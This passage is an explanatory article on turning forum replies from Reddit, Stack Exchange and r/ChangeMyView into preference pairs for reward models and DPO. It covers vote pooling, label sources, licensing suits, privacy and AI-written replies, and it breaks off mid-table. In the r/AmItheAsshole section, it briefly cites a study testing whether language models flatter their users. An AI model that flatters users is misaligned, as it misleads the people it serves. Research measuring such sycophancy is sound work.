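# Using Several Replies to One Forum Post as Preference Data for Language Models

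## Forum threads, preference pairs and how models are trained on them

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, both good and bad. A second stage of training steers it towards the answers people want. To show why this stage is needed, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers.

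Much of this steering relies on preference data, records of which of two answers to the same request people liked better. AI companies usually pay annotators to make these comparisons, but public forums are another source. On a site such as Reddit, one person asks a question, many people answer it, and readers vote the answers up or down. Any two of the answers can then serve as a better and a worse response. Researchers have built datasets of several hundred thousand such pairs, and in some cases more than a million. But forums publish only vote totals, so it is often unclear whose preference a pair records.

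### The parts of a thread

A thread opens with a post. Suppose someone writes in a gardening forum at nine in the morning, "My tomato seedlings are tall and floppy. What am I doing wrong?" By evening the post has three replies.

| Reply | Time | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:10 | "Too little light. Hang a lamp right above them." | 41 |
| B | 11:30 | "They are stretching for light. Lower the lamp, and when you repot, bury the stem up to the first leaves. It will grow roots." | 87 |
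| C | 9:25 | "Just buy plants in May like the rest of us." | 3 |

On Reddit, a reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Reply B's score of 87 could come from 90 upvotes and 4 downvotes. Reply C's score of 3 could come from 2 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 30 upvotes and 28 downvotes, so a reply that few people voted on can have the same score as one that divided readers almost evenly.

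People also answer the replies. Someone may ask a commenter what kind of lamp to buy, and the commenter may respond. Dataset builders tend to drop these exchanges. For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models on votes from different subreddits, Reddit communities that each have their own subject, members and norms. They kept only the comments made directly under the post and discarded everyone's names. This left the subreddit, the post, and each reply's text, votes and posting time. The time matters because an early reply has longer to collect votes.

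The Hugging Face page for the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, a collection of 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, lists much the same fields and includes a warning that scores are relative. Replies get higher scores in busy subreddits and under busy posts, so scores of 87 under one post and 300 under another are weak evidence of which reply was better.

### From replies to preference pairs

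A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking which answer is preferred. The usual notation is $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. In forum data, the post is the prompt $x$ and the replies are the candidate answers. Going by votes, the gardening thread yields B over A, B over C and A over C. A thread with $n$ replies yields up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. SHP draws on at most 50 comments from any post, which caps a thread at 1,225 pairs, though its other filters leave far fewer.

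Both answers in a preference pair must respond to the same prompt, because otherwise the label mixes the quality of the answer with the popularity of the question. A dull reply under a photograph of a giant pumpkin may outscore excellent advice about seedlings because more people saw the pumpkin post. Comparing two replies under one post removes most of this difference in audience.

A thread meets this condition without anyone intending it. Nobody in the gardening forum compared A with B, and a reader who upvoted B may never have scrolled as far as A. The dataset builder makes the comparison by putting the two vote totals side by side. The replies to one post are "naturally contrastive" in that they are different people's attempts at the same request, already written and voted on. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, built a dataset of 1.3 million examples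 partly from Reddit, on the grounds that several responses to one post "naturally reflect diverse preferences". They also point out that a builder can designate any reply as preferred over any other. The builder therefore needs a basis for choosing, such as the votes or some knowledge of a particular reader. For example, a gardener who gave up on seedlings years ago might well pick C.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that a pair gives a clearer signal when its two answers differ in few respects, and it cites SHP as a dataset whose paired answers are "not guaranteed to be especially comparable". The sample shown on Hugging Face illustrates the problem. A cook wants to break ten pounds of raspberries down to the individual seeds. One reply suggests soaking them in an enzyme. The other says that raspberry stains fade within weeks and hopes that a woman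 gets nice photos of the ones on her dress. The replies differ in topic, tone and usefulness, but the pair has only one preference label.

### The Bradley-Terry model and reward models

To train on pairs, we need a rule that connects a label to something a model can compute. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a number called its reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend on the difference between their rewards:

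$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If reply B's reward exceeds reply A's by 1, the chance that B wins is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for disagreement, since with a gap of 1 the reply with the lower reward still wins roughly one comparison in four.

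Nobody observes these rewards directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on learning from human feedback, describes the standard way to build one. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. The model scores the post with the preferred reply, giving $r_w$, and then the post with the other reply, giving $r_l$. Training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred reply scores 1 higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, in which case training adjusts the model more strongly.

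The formula also shows why both answers in a pair need the same prompt. If both rewards change by the same amount, and that amount depends only on the prompt, the difference between them stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions that differ only by such an amount predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model. Rewards learned from pairs are therefore comparable only within a prompt. Forum scores have the same limitation, so they suit this method better than they might first appear to.

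In the older method, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike its training data.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the goal of the older recipe, which is high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. That goal has a known best solution:

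$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model. Write $\Delta(y)$ for $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on answer $y$. Then:

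$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. When we put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to one prompt, the term cancels. With answers to two different posts it would remain, and the method would fail. What is left after the cancellation is a loss that involves only the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model:

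$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

$\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ compares the probability that the model in training would write the preferred reply, word for word, in answer to the post with the probability that the reference model would. It is zero if training has not changed that probability, positive if the reply has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. $\Delta_\theta(y_l)$ does the same for the less preferred reply. Subtracting $\Delta_\theta(y_l)$ from $\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ gives how much more the preferred reply has gained, and multiplying by $\beta$ converts that into a gap in reward. The logistic function turns the gap into the probability that the preferred reply wins, the negative logarithm turns a low probability into a large penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over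 all the pairs.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that $y_w$ is preferred, requires $\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ to exceed $\Delta_\theta(y_l)$ by 10. Training then has to shift the odds between the two replies by a factor of about 22,000. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model handles one at a time. For a reply of a hundred tokens, making each one about 10% more likely is therefore enough, if the other reply's probability stays the same. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference because it reaches the same reward gap with a smaller shift.

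Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the other down, with a stronger push for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two probabilities, and Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that training can lower both as long as that of the less preferred reply falls further. The loss also has no term for the difference between the replies' scores. It treats a pair with scores of 87 and 41 the same as a pair with scores of 42 and 41, unless the dataset builder removes pairs with close scores beforehand.

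The standard procedure also assumes that the reference model generated both answers, but people wrote the forum replies, and the model might never have produced anything like them. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training a model to imitate the preferred answers and then using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

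DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made it work. Many well-known models have used it since, including Llama 3 Instruct and the open models Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. Reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO in several comparisons, but Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

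### Pairs from annotators, and their cost

Good preference data is expensive when a company commissions it. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes how a developer hires a data vendor, agrees on long written instructions, and gives the vendor's workers access to a model. A worker enters a prompt, reads two answers, and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training usually uses only which answer won, not by how much. The data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and a fairly small contract costs around $500,000. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. The company screened them with a test, trained them, and supported them in a shared chat room, but they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*,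 Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by an AI model.

At those prices, 385,000 human comparisons, the number of pairs in SHP, would cost from about $385,000 to nearly $4 million. Kumar and colleagues turned to Reddit because they thought academic researchers could not feasibly collect extensive preferences from individual users. Price alone is now a weaker reason to use forums, because an AI judge could label the same number of pairs for less than $4,000. The better reason is that people with real questions wrote the posts, and other people wrote the replies and voted on them.

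A developer who uses forum data does not have to commission prompts, answers or votes, but still has to choose threads whose posts work as prompts and whose replies are worth learning from. The next step is to label the pairs, which means deciding whose preferences the labels represent. The last is to test whether the trained model has learned those preferences or only something correlated with them, such as a preference for longer replies.

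## Whose preferences a thread of replies shows

Li and colleagues argue for using Reddit because they take varied replies to reflect varied preferences. This is a reasonable first guess, since people choose how to answer, but the gardening thread alone shows only that three people wrote differently. A preference pair also requires someone who prefers one reply to the other.

A preference label can represent a community preference, which is the answer a group's pooled votes favour, or an individual preference, which is the answer one identifiable person would choose from two. Dataset builders can take this label from four sources, each of which works only under certain assumptions.

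| Source of the label | Example from the gardening thread | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes | B beats A by 87 to 41 | Readers saw both replies and upvoted the one they thought better |
| The poster's choice | The gardener marks A as the answer that helped | The gardener read the other replies too |
| The replier's own words | The author of C, who was flippant, would like flippant answers | People like to receive the kind of reply they write |
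| A model's label | A model rates C as blunt and assigns it to a reader who likes bluntness | The rating is right, and such a reader would pick C |

### Pooled votes

Kumar and colleagues use upvotes as a stand-in for what a subreddit prefers, and they make no claim about its individual members. Some arithmetic shows why that caution is justified. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 60 prefer the short one. A reward model fitted to their choices settles on the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 60%:

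$$r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{long}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

A language model that always gives the short answer fails the 40 people who prefer the long one, and training can produce a model that almost always does this. The best solution under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the short answer over the long one by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which equals $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 58, so a model that began with even odds would give the short answer over the long one 98% of the time. It would keep to the 60/40 split only with $\beta = 1$.

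Forum data lose the 40 people even earlier, because a 60/40 vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

Pooling can also erase strong preferences. If 90% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size prefer the short answer, the two groups together split 50/50. The fitted gap is then $\ln 1 = 0$, and the reward model rates the answers as equal, although most people in each group clearly favour one of them. If the model also receives the name of the group, the gap becomes $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in the first group and −2.2 in the second. It then predicts a given person's choice correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect with two users, where a shared reward averages one user's preference for a formal answer with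 the other's for a casual one and suits neither user.

Real subreddits are much less neatly opposed. When Kumar and colleagues gave a reward model the subreddit's name, its accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points on science forums and by 1.2 points on forums about gender and sexuality. Identifying the group also doesn't help predict the preferences of the 10% of its members who disagree with the rest.

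With three or more answers, pooling preferences can favour one that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries and three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. On average, long and short summaries are worth 1.33 and medium ones only 1. But when a medium summary is compared with a long one, two of the three types mildly prefer the medium one, while the first type strongly prefers the long one but casts only a third of the votes. The medium summary therefore wins 50.3% of comparisons with the long one and, by symmetry, with the short one. DPO ranks answers by how often they win, so it puts the medium summary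 first.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. For example, if 60 of 100 people pick the short answer, each of the 100 might pick it six times out of ten, or 60 might always pick it and 40 never. The labels look the same in both cases, but only the second gives a reason to treat people differently.

Linking two labels to each person is enough to tell the cases apart. If everyone wavers, a person asked twice will pick the short answer both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If there are two fixed camps, the probability is 60%. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much people differ, then correct DPO's loss to account for it. Ignoring these differences can have a modest effect. In a test with simulated readers who favoured long, short or mid-length text, DPO matched the average reward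 on 67.4% of pairs with anonymous labels and 71.7% with labels that all three types had agreed on.

Vote totals don't show who cast each vote. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded individual votes, along with everything else that 309 Reddit users did on the site for a year. When these users voted on a post, 73% of the time they had not first viewed its content. The figure for replies may well be lower, because a reply's text is already on the page and a linked article's is not. Still, a vote may not be a judgement of the text, even when it can be traced to one person.

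### The choice of the person who posted

Some question-and-answer forums, such as those in the Stack Exchange network, let the asker mark one answer as accepted. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) reports that Stack Exchange askers did so for 59% of questions, in both technical and non-technical communities, and that acceptance generally means the asker found the answer helpful. Accepting an answer is one person's choice among several answers to the same question, which is close to what an individual preference pair requires.

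Kasela, Pasi and colleagues (2023), in *SE-PQA*, collected data from 50 Stack Exchange communities to study personalized search. Of about a million questions with at least one answer, 525,030 had an accepted one. They note that the accepted answer may differ from the one with the most upvotes, and in the personalized version of their dataset they treat only the accepted answer as relevant. However, they first discarded every answer with a negative score. The dataset therefore lacks answers that helped the asker but that the community voted below zero, which would be the clearest cases of a person disagreeing with the crowd.

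The asker may also accept an answer because it has many votes, or voters may favor it because the asker accepted it. Vote totals keep growing after an answer is accepted, and *An Induced Multi-Relational Framework for Answer Selection in Community Question Answer Platforms* (2019) points out that it is unclear which votes came before the acceptance. How much an accepted answer reflects the asker's taste also depends on the question. Someone who accepts the answer that fixed their bicycle gears is mainly reporting that it worked, whereas a choice between two pieces of parenting advice depends more on the person choosing.

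On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta, the symbol Δ, and explains why. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied more than 20,000 of these threads. It counted only deltas from the poster, although other readers can award them too.

They also built pairs from the threads by matching each argument that won a delta with the losing argument in the same thread whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's. The two arguments therefore tended to make similar points in different ways. They kept only threads with at least ten challengers and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last comment, so the poster had probably seen the alternatives. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. Predicting the winner from measures of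 how much a reply's wording overlapped with the post was correct for 65% of test pairs, compared with about 60% for reply length alone.

A delta is an imperfect sign of preference. Timing affects who receives one, since the first two people to challenge a post were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. A delta also records persuasion, which is narrower than liking. A poster may enjoy a reply but remain unconvinced, or concede a point to someone they found rude. *Change My View?* (2026) describes the delta as an "idiosyncratic, binary signal" that almost certainly misses smaller shifts of opinion. The losing reply in a pair may therefore also have changed the poster's opinion, but not enough to earn a delta.

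### The replier's own words

Most people leave few accepted answers or deltas, but an active Reddit user may write thousands of replies. One could try to infer the user's preferences from what those replies include, how long they are and how kind they are. This assumes that these choices reflect the user's idea of a good reply, and that the user would like to receive replies of the same kind.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this argument to text from across the web. In its example, someone writes that a cast-iron pan is the best way to cook a steak. One language model turns the text into a question about cooking steak and writes several answers. A second model scores the answers using the original text as a reference, so an answer recommending the pan scores higher than one recommending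 the grill. The second model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 65.6% of test pairs when it had the reference text and 55.2% when it didn't. The test did not involve the people who wrote the texts. Still, inferring a writer's preference this way is fairly safe when the writer has stated an opinion and the answers differ on that opinion.

Inferring the replies people want from the replies they write is much less safe for tone. Li and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a user who responds sarcastically to a parent's story about potty training. Another parent then asks for advice about a ten-year-old daughter with ADHD and dyslexia who struggles at school. One reply is encouraging, and the other tells the parent to get professional help and stop "expecting miracles from strangers on the internet". The sarcastic user in the illustration prefers the harsh reply. But someone who enjoys being sarcastic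 to strangers may want kindness when their own child is in trouble. An experienced grower may answer a question in one line because it comes up every week, but want a full explanation when asking about taxes.

People also reply for reasons other than giving a good answer. The person who wrote reply C may just have wanted to be funny. r/ChangeMyView invites readers to argue the other side, so a person may defend a view there without holding it.

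People's moods also affect what they write, as Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) showed in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*. They gave paid participants either an easy quiz or a very hard one, then asked them to comment on a political article that already had three ordinary comments or three hostile ones under it. After the easy quiz and ordinary comments, 35% of participants' comments counted as trolling, which included swearing and personal attacks. This rose to 49% with the hard quiz alone, 47% with hostile comments alone, and 68% with both. Cheng and colleagues also analysed 16 million comments on CNN's website and found that a person's recent mood and the state of the discussion together predicted trolling better than the person's history of trolling.

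The experiment used one divisive article, and advice forums are probably calmer. But it is directly relevant to inferring a trait such as agreeableness from a few replies, because the same person could look agreeable in one thread and hostile in the next. A larger sample from many threads would average out some of this variation, but it would not remove the difference between what people write and what they like to read.

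Li and colleagues accept that people may behave differently on Reddit and with a chatbot. They also call their personas, the descriptions or samples of behaviour that tell a model whose taste to follow, inferred proxies rather than verified self-reports. Their defence is that the way preferences show themselves through interactions "remains consistent across platforms", which they state as a premise without citing a test. This may hold for some tastes, since someone who likes detail on Reddit plausibly likes it from a chatbot as well. But the defence doesn't address whether what people write on Reddit shows what they like there, which is also doubtful.

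### Verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole

On r/AmItheAsshole, a large subreddit, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Those who reply do state a judgement of their own, using a tag such as NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"). Other tags mean that everyone is to blame, that no one is, or that the person replying needs more information.

The forum also pools these verdicts. After 18 hours, a bot takes the tag from the highest-scored comment and makes it the official verdict (*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022). Some studies also rely on the top comment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses it as the ground truth about who was at fault when testing whether language models flatter their users. This suits a question about the community's view, but it leaves out the views of everyone who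 disagreed.

Keeping the verdicts separate lets researchers study the people who gave them. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) used 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters, each of whom had given more than five. They trained models to predict a person's verdict on a post using that person's other comments. When they split the verdicts at random between training and testing, accuracy reached 86%, and it was just as high for commenters absent from the training data. For situations absent from it, accuracy fell to between 66.5% and 69.6%, below the 71% that always guessing "not at fault" would have scored. On a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight, the models still beat that guess, scoring at most 56.2 against 50. Much of their apparent success in predicting individuals had come from training on other people's verdicts about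 the same situation.

Far more data per person helps somewhat. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *SOLAR*, asked GPT-4o to predict the judgements of the eight most active commenters, each with at least 1,782 verdicts. On the same kind of measure, the model scored 72.2 when its prompt contained comments by other people and 75.0 when it contained random comments by the same person. The best method, which selected past comments where the person had weighed similar values against each other, reached 78.1. For two commenters who rarely blamed the poster, adding their own random comments raised the score from 64.5 to 73.3, so part of what the model learned may have been simply that they were lenient.

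The verdicts may not be fully independent either. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the forum, showed some of them how Reddit users had split, and then asked again. Seeing the split raised the share who changed their verdict or became less confident from 5.3% to 15.9%. Reading a thread before replying may influence people in the same way, though most people in the experiment kept their view.

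A verdict concerns the poster's conduct, not the quality of a reply. A builder who makes a preference pair from it must assume that someone who wrote NTA would prefer a reply that also says NTA. This is plausible for many readers, and it assumes less than inferring a taste for sarcasm from a sarcastic comment. But someone who defends the poster may still prefer a thoughtful reply that blames the poster to a lazy one that does not. The verdict also gives no basis for choosing between two replies that reach the same verdict.

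### Labels assigned by a model

A builder can also skip human choices and have a language model label each reply afterwards for how strongly it shows traits such as agreeableness or an interest in science. The builder then names one reply as preferred and describes a reader whose tastes would fit that choice. Li and colleagues built most of their dataset in roughly this way.

A label of this kind means that if a reader wants blunt answers, they would prefer C to B. This can be true even if no such reader ever visited the gardening forum, and the builder can reverse the pair by describing a reader who dislikes bluntness. Such pairs could teach a model to follow a stated taste, but they don't show how common that taste is or whether the person who wrote C has it.

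### Which labels support claims about individuals

A claim about an individual usually requires several choices that the dataset builder can trace to that person. Accepted answers and deltas are the easiest to trace, but there are few per person. About 80% of the users in Kasela and colleagues' data wrote no more than two questions or answers, and the r/ChangeMyView training data averages about 1.5 threads per poster. Verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole are more plentiful. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) uses 126,716 comments from 18,111 people, or about seven each. However, these verdicts support claims about a person's moral judgement, not about which style of answer that person likes.

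Methods that share information between people can learn more from a few choices. Lee, Kweon and colleagues train a set of reward functions shared by everyone, each of which can capture one aspect of an answer, such as conciseness or formality. They then estimate only how much weight a particular person gives to each. Their method treats the estimate as less certain when the person's choices are few or inconsistent. It still needs real choices to start from, which neither vote totals nor a model's labels can supply.

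The argument from authorship would be useful if it held, because replies are much more plentiful than recorded choices. A researcher could test it on Stack Exchange, where the same person may answer other people's questions and accept answers to their own. About 62,000 users in Kasela and colleagues' data wrote at least five questions or answers. Among those who both wrote answers and accepted them, the researcher could check whether people who write short, blunt answers also tend to accept answers like that.

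## Obtaining threads and filtering the replies

The best-known datasets of Reddit preferences stop in early 2023. Until then, the Pushshift project collected Reddit's posts and comments through the site's API, the interface that lets programs request data, and regularly released copies. Kumar and colleagues built the ComPRed dataset from a copy collected in April 2023, which they took from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. They describe this copy as the last licensed public Reddit dataset, since support for Pushshift's API has ended. Li and colleagues drew 1.23 million of their 1.31 million examples from ComPRed.

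Reddit changed the price of its API in 2023. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) note that many communities restricted posting in protest between June and August of that year. They were still able to sample posts and comments up to November 2025 using Arctic Shift, a maintained successor to Pushshift. Dataset builders can therefore still find recent threads, but it has become harder to know whether they may use them and whether humans wrote them.

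SHP used Reddit's own API instead, before the price change. According to the Hugging Face page, Reddit makes it very difficult to get more than the top 1,000 posts from a subreddit. The collection therefore started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and added the results of a search for the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. This method favours popular threads, so an ordinary question with three replies, like the one about seedlings, would have had little chance of being included.

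Old threads suit some subjects better than others. Advice on floppy seedlings stays useful for decades, but SHP also contains 23,287 pairs from r/LegalAdvice, where answers can become outdated when laws change.

### Licences and lawsuits

Reddit and Google made a licensing deal in February 2024. Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of taking its content without permission, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Anthropic moved the case from a California state court to a federal one in July 2025, arguing that the case was really about copyright. A federal judge sent it back in March 2026. She found that Reddit's claims concern the site's rules on access, the load on its servers, and the privacy commitments it had made to users.

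The distinction matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract claims. But the ruling decides only which court hears the case. Its statements about what Anthropic did rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

In its other suit, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, of collecting Reddit posts from Google's result pages, and the AI search company Perplexity of obtaining them that way. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported in August that the suit can proceed. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) objects that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. A judge dismissed a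 similar suit by Google against SerpApi that summer but left Google free to refile.

These suits are against companies, and none of the rulings decides whether a researcher may train a model on an old archive. SHP's builders had no agreement with Reddit and relied on its API terms, under which users own what they write and Reddit grants a revocable licence to copy and display it. They believed that Pushshift had released its copies without a licence, whereas Kumar and colleagues call the copy they used licensed. Li and colleagues license their own dataset for non-commercial use, but that licence does not determine what rights they had in the original posts.

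### Deletion, personal information and consent

Even a clear licence from Reddit would not mean that the people in the threads had agreed to this use. Nobody asked the cook who wanted to know how to take apart ten pounds of raspberries, or the people who replied and voted, whether a language model might learn from their posts and votes.

People can delete a reply from Reddit but not from copies that others already hold. ComPRed's filters drop replies that their authors deleted before the copy was complete, but a reply deleted a year later would remain in the dataset. To honour later deletions, a builder would have to periodically check each reply against the live site. SHP includes every reply's ID, which makes such a check possible, but a reader could also use the ID to find the original comment and its author's username.

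Li and colleagues discard usernames and account numbers and run an automatic filter for details such as email addresses and phone numbers, but they acknowledge that the text may still disclose personal information. One post printed in their paper describes a visit to urgent care and gives the type and month of the writer's surgery, which such a filter would not catch. A distinctive sentence may also be enough to find the original post with a search engine.

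The risk of identifying someone grows when a dataset links many replies to one account. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect posting histories because their sample included communities for grief, abuse survivors and people in crisis, where following an account could reveal who someone is. Kumar and colleagues give privacy as an advantage of studying communities instead of individuals. Removing every username limits what the data can show about any one person's taste, because the builder can no longer tell which choices came from the same person.

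### Replies written by language models

Replies posted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 may have been written with AI. The most recent estimate for replies comes from Pangram, which makes a detector of AI-written text. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram classed 98% of Reddit replies as human-written between April and June 2026. Posts that open threads contained AI text far more often. Of all the Reddit texts in the sample, 13% of those over 250 words were fully AI-generated, compared with 3% of those between 50 and 250 words.

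*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes an AI-text detector, flagged about 5% of the Reddit posts its users scanned from July to October 2026 as AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. Forum replies still appear to be written by humans much more often than the web as a whole.

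All of these figures have gaps. Pangram's data come from people who installed its browser extension and agreed to share what they scrolled past, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam, browsing data suggests*. These users may not read the same subreddits as everyone else. The sample also excludes text under 50 words, such as all three replies in the gardening thread.

A more serious problem is that detectors are unreliable on replies. Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models answer real Reddit posts from before ChatGPT, then measured how often a detector scored a machine-written reply as more machine-like than a human one. Guessing would give 50%. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, reached 79% for replies by GPT-4o but only 55% to 66% for three newer models. Binoculars, a second detector, did better, at 94% for GPT-4o and 70% for GLM-5.2, the newest of the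 four.

A comparison of advice and hobby communities showed no sign that machine-written comments had increased more in the advice communities by 2024–25. The comparison cancels out some detector errors, but it cannot show how many comments in either group were machine-written. It would also miss a rise from models the detectors cannot recognize.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran Fast-DetectGPT on nine million long comments posted to 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%. The share was low overall but reached 6.3% on r/askscience and 7.7% on r/malefashionadvice in July 2023. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimate. The highest peak, 8.5% on r/teenagers, is less convincing because the detector was already flagging text there before ChatGPT existed, much of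 it repetitive and unpunctuated.

The share of pairs containing a machine-written reply is larger than the share of replies that are machine-written, because each pair has two replies. If 2% of replies are machine-written and a builder pairs replies at random, about 4% of pairs contain at least one. If 5% are machine-written, nearly one pair in ten does.

However, pairs based on votes are not random, and machine-written replies may do well in them. La Cava and colleagues compared scores in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found no consistent difference in 76, but machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. Ten of those 25 came from r/relationship_advice, where a machine-written comment outscored a human one about 28 percentage points more often than the reverse.

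Length may explain part of this, because the machine-written comments were longer and the comparison did not match comments by length or topic. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found that LinkedIn users' AI-assisted posts drew more reactions and comments than the same users' other posts, and that length accounted for about 60% of the association. Readers may also reward length in forum replies, although these differ from LinkedIn posts.

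A machine-written reply is poor evidence of how people answer one another, though a high score can still be evidence of what readers like. Two replies from the same chatbot also offer little of the variety that made the thread useful. A model trained on such replies would learn an older model's habits as if they were human preferences. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments in advice communities expressed more support and admiration than human ones, but less knowledge and shared experience.

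Running a detector over new threads would remove some machine-written replies. But detectors are more likely to mistake writing by non-native English speakers for machine writing, so this would also remove some of the variety among human replies. Excluding accounts might work better, because La Cava and colleagues attribute all the machine-written comments they found to about 2% of active users. But excluding accounts requires usernames, which dataset builders discard to protect privacy.

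Some of the votes are fake too. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit was removing nearly two million fake votes a day in July 2026. Any fake votes that Reddit missed would still count towards a reply's score.

SHP avoids most machine-written text because all its posts date from before 2023. ComPRed's copy is a few months newer and may include replies from just after ChatGPT's release, when La Cava and colleagues found the highest concentration of machine-written comments.

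### The filters in working order

After obtaining the threads, a builder will find it easiest to choose communities first, then posts, then replies, and only then compare replies with each other. This order avoids scoring millions of pairs from threads that would be filtered out anyway. The table lists the rules for SHP and ComPRed, as given by the Hugging Face page and by Kumar and colleagues.

| Rule | SHP | ComPRed |
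|---|---|---|
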